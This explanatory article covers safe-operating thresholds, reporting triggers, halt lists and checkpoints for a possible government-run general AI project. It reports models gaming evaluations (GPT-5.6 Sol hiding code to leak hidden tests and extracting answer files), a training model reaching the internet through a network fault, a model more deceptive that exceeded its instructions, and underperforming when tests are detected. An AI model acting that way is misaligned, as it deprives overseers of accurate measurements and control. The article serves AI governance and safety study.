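# Safe operating thresholds and monitoring for a government-developed general AI

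## Plans for a government-built general AI and what sets it apart

A general AI (or AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Private companies do most of the work towards one. Since 2024, several authors have argued that a government, in most accounts the United States government, may take over this work, and a few have tried to design the safety rules such a project would need. Much of their design work concerns thresholds and monitoring. Safe operating thresholds are measured levels of ability or risk at which the developer must report to someone or stop. Monitoring is the continuous recording and review of what the system does, so that people notice trouble between tests. Companies already apply both kinds of rules to their own models. A state that built its own model would face different pressures, and it is unclear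 whether these would make the rules stronger or weaker.

### Basic terms

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. In pre-training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights as the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. In post-training, the developer tunes the result to follow instructions, do better in particular fields and refuse certain requests. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware to run them has the model, which is why authors who plan for a state project worry so much about theft.

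Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Raw compute is a poor guide to a model's ability because training methods keep improving. Effective compute adjusts for these improvements. If a developer uses four times as much compute as it did on its last model, and its new methods need half as much compute to reach the same result, effective compute has grown eightfold.

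An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but never do so unless someone asks. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that serious harm could come at this stage or earlier. Thieves could steal the weights of a model that only its developers use, the developers could misuse it themselves, and a capable enough model could copy its own weights to outside computers before its training had finished.

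Companies usually deploy a model internally before releasing it as a product. A state might only ever use its model internally, in which case rules that take effect at public release would never apply to it.

### How the idea developed

The best-known version of the idea is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some kind of general AI project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would decide military conflicts, and that officials would step in once they saw this. His main claim, which he called descriptive, is that the state will get involved whether or not it does the job well. He added that hardly anyone had worked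 out how to organise such a project or what its checks and balances should be.

Five months later, the idea reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI, modeled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of the 32 the Commission made that year.

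The Commission defines general AI loosely, which matters for anyone who has to set thresholds. It describes general AI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A project could build the equivalent of an expert colleague, which fits the first description, well before it built something close to superintelligence, which the second implies, and the risks would be very different. The freelance journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter made a more basic objection, that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". Two members of the Commission were still making the case when Axios (2025) interviewed them the following February.

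*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) addresses practical questions that Aschenbrenner had left open. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how a US project could work and how it could fail. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, laboratory researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and data centre builders. They also visited a working AI data centre with a team of former special forces operators. The group concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

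This kind of evidence is useful for finding practical problems that software researchers would miss. It is much weaker support for the report's broadest claims, such as that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the authors blacked out long passages, so outsiders cannot check the basis for those claims.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote her report on the Pivotal Fellowship and published it in September 2025. Her method was the semi-structured interview, a conversation that follows prepared topics but leaves room to depart from them, with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise. Her question is how to limit the damage if it happens, and her answer is a set of seven "safety features":

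- rules for reporting danger upwards
- procedures for pausing
- a Board with legal power to approve or refuse training runs and internal deployment
- separate teams for audit and for estimating risk
- a division that tracks rival countries and plans for crises
- a research programme on verifying international agreements
- a plan for AI systems that do AI research themselves

Nobody has tried this set of rules on a real AI project. She assembled it from expert opinion and from precedents in other fields, including nuclear regulation, intelligence cables and car factories. She acknowledges that the science of testing and controlling models is immature, and accepts that a project following her rules would therefore reach general AI later than one that did not.

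The two reports overlap more than their tone suggests. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, Harris and Harris want whistleblower protection, checks set up before they are needed, and the ability to halt if control looks too difficult. They disagree about China. Harris and Harris want first to build and keep a lead, partly by actively disrupting Chinese AI projects, and they report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously at present. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep authoritarian states from dominating through AI, but she wants leaders to stay willing to give up the race. If the project stopped because of a credible catastrophic risk, she would have the United States tell China, with evidence, and seek a treaty. All three writers place some hope in chips that could verify an agreement without trust between the parties, though Harris and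 Harris think such chips are years away.

### Degrees of state control

A government can influence AI development without running it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with shareholdings, subsidies, purchasing, access to computing power and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and he thinks that by this definition it has already begun. He cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and similar reports about the Indian company Sarvam AI.

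Contracts go further, since they let the state decide what it pays for. The Commission's recommendation relies mainly on them. It would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The company would still control much else under such a contract. When a member of the public asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to hand a general AI to the Defense Department, the company's head of national security partnerships said no, explaining that "We control which models we deploy," in an exchange that SoylentNews relayed.

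The Defense Production Act lets the government remove part of that choice. It allows the President to make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. In early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Fortune described this as "a sort of soft nationalization".

Aschenbrenner expected laboratories, cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture for a national AI project, with a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Harris and Harris also think the project would have to be a public-private partnership. If one department had to oversee it, they would choose the Department of Energy for its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the experts they asked, including some inside government,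 thought the government would manage the project's daily operations badly. They would limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what she calls the extreme end of the range, a single project under the government's direct control. In her account, the government might leave the companies' ownership unchanged but use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a competing frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability. She notes that the text of the act appears to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

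Ownership and centralisation are separate. A state could buy every laboratory and still let them race one another, or it could direct the only project without owning any laboratory. Thresholds depend on centralisation because other developers can easily undercut a rule that binds only one of them.

### The argument over nationalisation

Supporters of state control usually begin with security. Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report that partly supports this, finding that such theft may be impossible to stop without government help. That finding supports a bigger role for the state in guarding private laboratories, but it does not by itself show that the state should run them.

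Who should command the system is the harder question. Aschenbrenner considers it reckless to leave a decisive weapon with a company's chief executive, when constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. Harris and Harris doubt that those restraints would hold, because their designers did not have superintelligence in mind and a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They still prefer a US project with strong checks to the alternatives. The strength of the argument for government command depends on whether those checks are in place first.

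The case also has supporters on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold while jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. After readers read his column as a call to rescue the companies, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wants expropriation and would never call for a bailout. He objects to who owns the technology, so changing the owner would leave most questions about safe operation open.

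Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that any particular one is wrong. Governments kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, for example, and few people regret it.

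The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is disputed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a good deal from nuclear oversight but concedes one important difference. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched uranium, but they would find no physical trace at a data centre to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

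In early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

### Where things stood in late 2026

US policy in the autumn of 2026 proved Altman right. In September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House accord, a pledge on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord is based on a voluntary framework of outside safety audits and stronger internal controls, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

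He then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, unless the White House extends its term. At the first meeting, the members agreed to ask the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules. One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification.

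All of this concerns private laboratories. Officials familiar with the charter said that the Force would leave risk management primarily to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The reporting system might one day be useful to a state project, but none of the Force's published tasks prepares for one.

Other governments are spending heavily on AI, but as far as is publicly known, none is directing the development of its own frontier general model. Kalash's survey covers public computing power in India, AI "gigafactories" in the European Union, sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf and AI infrastructure as an industrial project in China. In each case the state pays for capacity or takes a share. A secret project would not appear in such a survey. Harris and Harris's sources all agreed that a US superintelligence project could not hide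 its energy use from rival states, but a project that foreign intelligence services can detect may stay hidden from the public for a long time.

### What changes when the developer is the state

Hastings-Woodhouse sees one large advantage in a central project. A government with the only project could set a single list of thresholds for pausing, and no domestic rival could gain by ignoring it. Companies have published thresholds at which they promise to add safeguards or stop, but each fears that a less careful competitor will pull ahead. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood when she wrote, let the company lower its required safeguards if such a competitor was outpacing it.

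The advantage is complete only if nobody else in the country can train a comparable model. Under the partnership that Harris and Harris describe, investors would earn returns from models that the project could safely sell, which would bring back some commercial pressure. Even a full monopoly would end only the domestic race. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that when test results are unclear, fear of a foreign adversary could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

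This fear motivates a state more than a company, because national security is the state's responsibility and probably its reason for starting the project. In Clayton's words, "The risk of not being first is high." Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. For example, the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

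Estimates of a rival's effort can depend heavily on the method used. In early 2025 China announced one trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure, or about $137 billion at market exchange rates. Harris and Harris instead adjust for Chinese prices, which gives about $275 billion, and they treat the larger figure as a sign that the race is already on. Their adjustment makes sense for wages and construction, but less so for equipment that China must buy abroad. An official deciding whether the project can pause for three months would have to choose between numbers like these. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who track foreign progress from those who build the model, so that the builders cannot exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

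Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. Harris and Harris expect that only a small group could know the facts behind major decisions, since leaks would help adversaries, and they recognise that this conflicts with their wish for democratic control. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress, and even the Vice President, did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any successor. Confirmation would give legislators a say over who runs the project, but no information about what a test had found or whether the project had crossed one of its own thresholds.

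A government can, at least in principle, investigate, regulate and prosecute a private laboratory. When the government is the developer, the officials who would normally enforce a safety rule answer to the same President who wants the system finished. Inspectors general and congressional auditors could examine a state project, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that they have the technical expertise to test how it handles risk. She would therefore add a specialised audit team, perhaps under an inspector general appointed for this project alone. An act of Congress would give the Board the power to forbid a training run.

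## Which thresholds are proposed and how they are measured

A Board with the power to forbid a training run needs to know when to use it. Most proposals base that decision on thresholds for the computation that goes into a model, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause. The Board would care most about harm, but harm is the hardest of the three to measure, and computation is by far the easiest.

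*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The scores in brackets below are averages on that scale. The survey did not ask whether thresholds suit AI at all, so the scores are more useful for comparing kinds of threshold than for judging the whole idea.

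### Compute thresholds

Developers usually state compute thresholds in FLOP (floating-point operations). They can estimate a run's compute before it starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time, and an inspector could check that estimate without seeing the model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

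Crossing a compute threshold normally triggers reports and tests rather than a halt. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies that planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, outline their safeguards and disclose their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require any particular test, and the government withdrew the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

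Compute becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve, and a developer that wants to stay under the threshold has a reason to look for such improvements. The experts agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they only weakly supported having compute thresholds at all (0.28). The most common use of these thresholds is to pick out models for closer testing. Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against this use (−0.17), while the rest supported it (0.79).

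### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests. The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In a red-team evaluation, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get the model to give dangerous help. An uplift study measures how much the model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only ordinary sources, such as the internet.

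*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends ways to make such tests trustworthy. Testers should have a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and they should add tools or extra training that an attacker could plausibly add. If a developer only compares its new model's danger with that of models already on the market, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. A state project would be similarly tempted to compare its model with a foreign rival's.

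Many documents blur the distinction between capability thresholds and red lines, which call for different responses. In the survey, a capability threshold is the point where a model needs more safeguards, and the developer may continue once they are in place. A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts supported a pause more strongly when a model crossed a red line (1.27) than when it crossed a capability threshold and the developer could not provide adequate safeguards (0.83). Hastings-Woodhouse would halt the project until effective safeguards are in place, so her halt thresholds are capability thresholds in the survey's sense, even though they sound like red lines.

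Tests can also miss abilities, because testers may fail to elicit them or because a model performs below its ability when it detects a test. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that many existing tests are too easy to show whether a model could cause a catastrophe. For instance, OpenAI's sample tests for weapons of mass destruction could show only whether a model was still in the company's "low" risk category. She wants the project to develop "limit evals", which test directly for an ability that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. These would be expensive. If it became clear that good tests could not be ready in time, she would consider that alone a reason to pause.

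### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected toll, although most governments would probably fear it more. A project would therefore want separate limits for different sizes and types of disaster, and the experts favoured separate limits for different harms (1.22).

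Nuclear and aviation regulators already use tolerable accident frequencies, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the equivalent probabilities for AI. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range. In the example above, if the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the expected toll could range from 1,000 deaths a year to one death every ten years. Regulators could not tell whether that risk was within a limit of 10 deaths a year.

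The survey results reflect this problem. The experts strongly agreed that a developer should examine any model more closely if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). Their average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically bar deployment. They also worried that companies would understate risks to stay under the threshold (1.44), and a government that fears losing an AI race has the same motive.

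Risk estimates can still help the project choose its capability thresholds. The project would start with a disaster it wants to avoid, work out which abilities would make that disaster likely, and test for those. The experts mildly supported this approach (0.56). It is more realistic than using risk estimates to decide whether a particular run may continue.

### When technical teams must report

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to project leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter; whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor; and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the Board, nominated officials in the executive branch, and the project's audit and risk teams.

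The quarterly report doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. It would also cover changes made without a larger training run, such as when staff give an existing model better tools. Its drawback is that a lot can change between reports.

She drew on company policies for the compute trigger. In the versions she cited in 2025, OpenAI ran its tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise. These figures may have changed since, because companies often rewrite their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists twelve company policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

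The choice of factor greatly affects how often leaders are alerted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls threefold each year. If raw compute stayed constant, that improvement would set off a twofold trigger about every eight months and a sixfold trigger about every 20 months. If the project also used four times as much raw compute each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. The sixfold trigger would then go off about every nine months and the twofold trigger a little over every three months, so the twofold trigger would add little to a quarterly report.

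Effective compute is also harder to audit than raw compute. An inspector can count chips and hours, but measuring how much compute a new training method saves requires training comparable models with and without it. The project's own researchers would normally do this, and a team that wanted to delay a report could choose a low estimate.

The third trigger, a listed ability, is the most direct, but it works only if the list is precise. Hastings-Woodhouse found that company policies in 2025 were too vague. Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model at level 4 of its safety scale, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI was the only company to name the tests it would use, but it had not said what scores would trigger a response. She wants the project to fund research on better definitions early, and to set its reporting thresholds very low until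 that research is done.

### The gap between reporting and halting

A reporting threshold has to be well below the halt threshold because the model may keep improving while people test it and argue about the results. Hastings-Woodhouse calls for a "significant buffer" between them but does not give a size. A worked example with illustrative numbers shows what the size depends on.

One measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete, given as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, and the project needs four months to finish its tests and reach a decision, the length will have doubled by the time the project decides. The report therefore has to come by the time the length reaches half the halt threshold.

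The measurement may also be too low. If the true task length could be 3.5 times the measured one, the buffer has to cover this as well, and the two factors multiply to give 7. A project that intended to halt at 40 hours would have to report at 40 ÷ 7, or about 5.7 hours. In general:

reporting threshold = halt threshold ÷ (error factor × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time))

The reporting threshold of 5.7 hours depends heavily on the doubling time. It would rise to 7.7 hours if task length doubled every seven months, and fall to 2.9 hours if it doubled every two months, perhaps because AI systems had begun to speed up the research. A delay of eight months instead of four would also lower the threshold to 2.9 hours. Better measurement that reduced the error factor from 3.5 to 2 would raise it to 10 hours.

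A large buffer can lead people to stop taking warnings seriously. In the original example, if the measurements turned out to be accurate, leaders would receive their first report about 11 months before the model reached the halt threshold, and would then see nothing happen for most of a year. Raman and colleagues raise a related concern that if halt thresholds treated any detectable rise in danger as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small rises. Raman and colleagues would instead use small rises to prompt deeper testing, which is roughly what a reporting threshold does.

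### Published lists of halt thresholds

Several groups have tried to list the abilities that should stop a project. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly to help them do so. Two months earlier, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a shorter list of red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. The table compares the main entries.

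| Danger | Berkeley threshold (2025) | Scientists' red line (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack | The system substantially increases someone's ability to design such weapons, or violates the biological or chemical weapons convention |
| Cyberattacks | The model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or changes attackers' methods faster than defences improve | The system can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
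| Autonomy | The model can copy itself or steal its own weights, or it substantially speeds up AI research | The system copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | The system consistently misleads designers or regulators about whether it could cross another red line |
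| Power seeking | No separate entry | The system acts to increase its own power and influence unduly |

The Berkeley list also covers manipulation, toxic content, discrimination, and job losses severe enough to leave large groups without a livelihood. Most of these risks would matter more once other agencies began to use a state project's model than while the project kept it inside a secure site.

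The Berkeley entry on faster AI research cites Holden Karnofsky, who in 2024 was working on "tripwire capabilities" at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A tripwire capability is one that a developer should not let a model reach without suitable safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the same term for her halt thresholds.

Both lists depend heavily on the word "substantially". Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase only as one larger than a detectable increase. Their example of a more exact rule is a model that speeds up machine learning research by y per cent and raises the likelihood of losing control by z per cent, but they leave both values for others to set. They are more specific about uncertainty. One option they give is to compare the halt threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, instead of the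 average result. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the testers need a larger sample before anyone can call the model safe.

They also advise setting some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because users can often persuade a model not to refuse or remove its refusals with a little extra training. This advice is especially relevant to a state project, since some of its staff would probably work with versions that never had safeguards.

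It is not obvious who should set the missing numbers. The experts rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Of everything in the survey, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). A secret project that set its own thresholds and checked its own results would go against both preferences.

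In July 2025, China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets two levels of threshold, "yellow lines" and "red lines". *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the approach behind the framework, describes a yellow line as a sign that a system may be about to cross a red one. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line must add protection and oversight before proceeding. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Setting a reporting threshold below a halt threshold follows the same logic.

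The laboratory has tested other developers' models against these lines. In the first round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Version 1.5 of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covered thirteen models, with new tests in five of the original seven risk areas. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and moderately hard problems quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Testing ended at the end of January 2026, so the results do not cover the more capable models that followed.

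The same research also found that a model became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. Such a change needs no extra compute, so a project that reported only when it scaled up compute could miss it.

### A fixed cap on compute

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose capping the size of training runs, which would avoid most of these measurement problems. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations worldwide. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the cap would prohibit new runs of either size. It would also rule out a government project to build general AI. Scher and colleagues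 intend this, because they want to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

Their argument is also a serious objection to capability thresholds. No one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a test can detect a dangerous ability only in a model that already has it. Once a model has such an ability, they point out, governments have to control its use as well as the training of the next model. A reporting buffer and tests during training reduce this problem for a state project, but they can't remove it if abilities arrive in sudden jumps.

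A fixed cap on compute limits ability less as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations today after one year, and one of about 10²⁶ after a little over four. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² after three years. Single discoveries can also weaken the cap. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

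For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods and ban groups of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Keeping the single numerical threshold meaningful would require a large inspection system.

A state project could adopt a weaker version in which the Board approves each training run up to a stated amount of compute, and the run stops there unless the Board approves more. Improvements in training methods would weaken this limit less because the Board would set a new one for each run.

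### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and obtained three very different results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculated the time horizon from how consistently the model finished each one.

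Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In some cases Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. In another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR counted these attempts. The last column below applies the earlier illustrative thresholds of 5.7 hours for a report and 40 hours for a halt.

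| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under the illustrative thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Report |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Halt |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Halt |

Even with the lowest estimate, a Board following the stricter rule that Raman and colleagues describe could not clear the model without more testing, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 40 hours, exactly at the illustrative halt threshold. There are reasonable arguments for each way of counting cheating. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but one that can find and exploit hidden faults in a test has shown a skill that matters for security. A project would have to choose its scoring rule before it saw the results, or its leaders could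 pick whichever rule let them continue.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and was below the level that OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. This judgement may well be right, but it relied partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential material, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

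METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more precise. It put the time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about 2.2 times the estimate, compared with 3.5 times for Sol under the usual scoring. Two results do not establish a trend, but longer time horizons can be expected to be harder to measure. The longest tasks in the test take a person about a day, so any reading of 40 hours is an extrapolation. Before a project could rely on a halt threshold at that level, it would need tasks that take a skilled person a full working week, and it would have to pay people to attempt them.

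### What a company did at its own threshold

Even a clear result does not guarantee that development will halt. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes the red lines in company policies as points where a developer must pause until it works out how to make the system safe. In September 2026, OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. It restricted access to the model's most powerful cyber functions but did not end development.

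OpenAI's response makes sense if Critical is a capability threshold, because restricting access is a safeguard and a developer with adequate safeguards may continue. Restricting access means giving up customers for a company, but the same rule would do very little in a state project that never planned to release its model, because the project would meet the condition from the first day. The state project's halt thresholds would have to specify whether the training run, a particular internal use or both must stop.

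## Checkpoints and the safety case

A halt threshold stops a project when a test result is bad enough. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes stopping the project at fixed points in every model's development, whatever the tests have found, until its technical teams convince the Board that the next step is safe. The teams would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

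This rule shifts the burden of proof. With thresholds alone, work continues unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, whereas at a checkpoint it stops unless the team shows that the model is safe. An inconclusive test is therefore a reason to stop at a checkpoint, but not under thresholds alone. METR's three conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might leave a Board arguing over whether the model had crossed a threshold, but no team could use them to show that it was safe.

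### The four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before and after pre-training, before internal deployment, and whenever the project wants to expand the model's permissions. The Board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. She does not list the documents each checkpoint should require, but the dangers at each stage and companies' recent experience suggest most of them.

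Before pre-training, the team has a final plan but no model. It can submit the planned compute, the training data, the security arrangements and a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models. The main danger is that the forecast is wrong and the model develops an unexpected ability during the run. Approval would allow one run of the stated size. Companies already delay runs at this stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to delay pre-training new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents.

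After pre-training, the team can submit test results from a real model. Approval at this checkpoint would cover a specified programme of post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model can learn to cheat this way, and it often has tools that let it act on other computers. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the company's network settings to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had voluntarily done something similar to this checkpoint that August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's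 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Before internal deployment, the team would submit test results for the finished model, with a list of who will use it and for what. The Board could approve some uses, such as safety research, and refuse others. The risk rises sharply once staff connect the model to real systems. At OpenAI, these can include the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. The Board could require the same sequence by approving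 a small trial first.

A model that fails here may still be worth keeping. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The company hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A state project would do this by returning to the checkpoint saved after pre-training, so it would not have to repeat the most expensive part of the work.

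A permission checkpoint applies whenever someone wants to give the model access to another system, more data or more computing power. The team has to consider the new permission together with those the model already has. Suppose a model may read its own weights for a safety experiment, and staff later ask to let it send files to another agency. Either permission might be harmless alone, but together they give the model a way to copy itself out of the site. Each approval would cover one permission for one purpose. A useful model would need many permissions, so these requests could easily take up more of the Board's time than all the other checkpoints combined.

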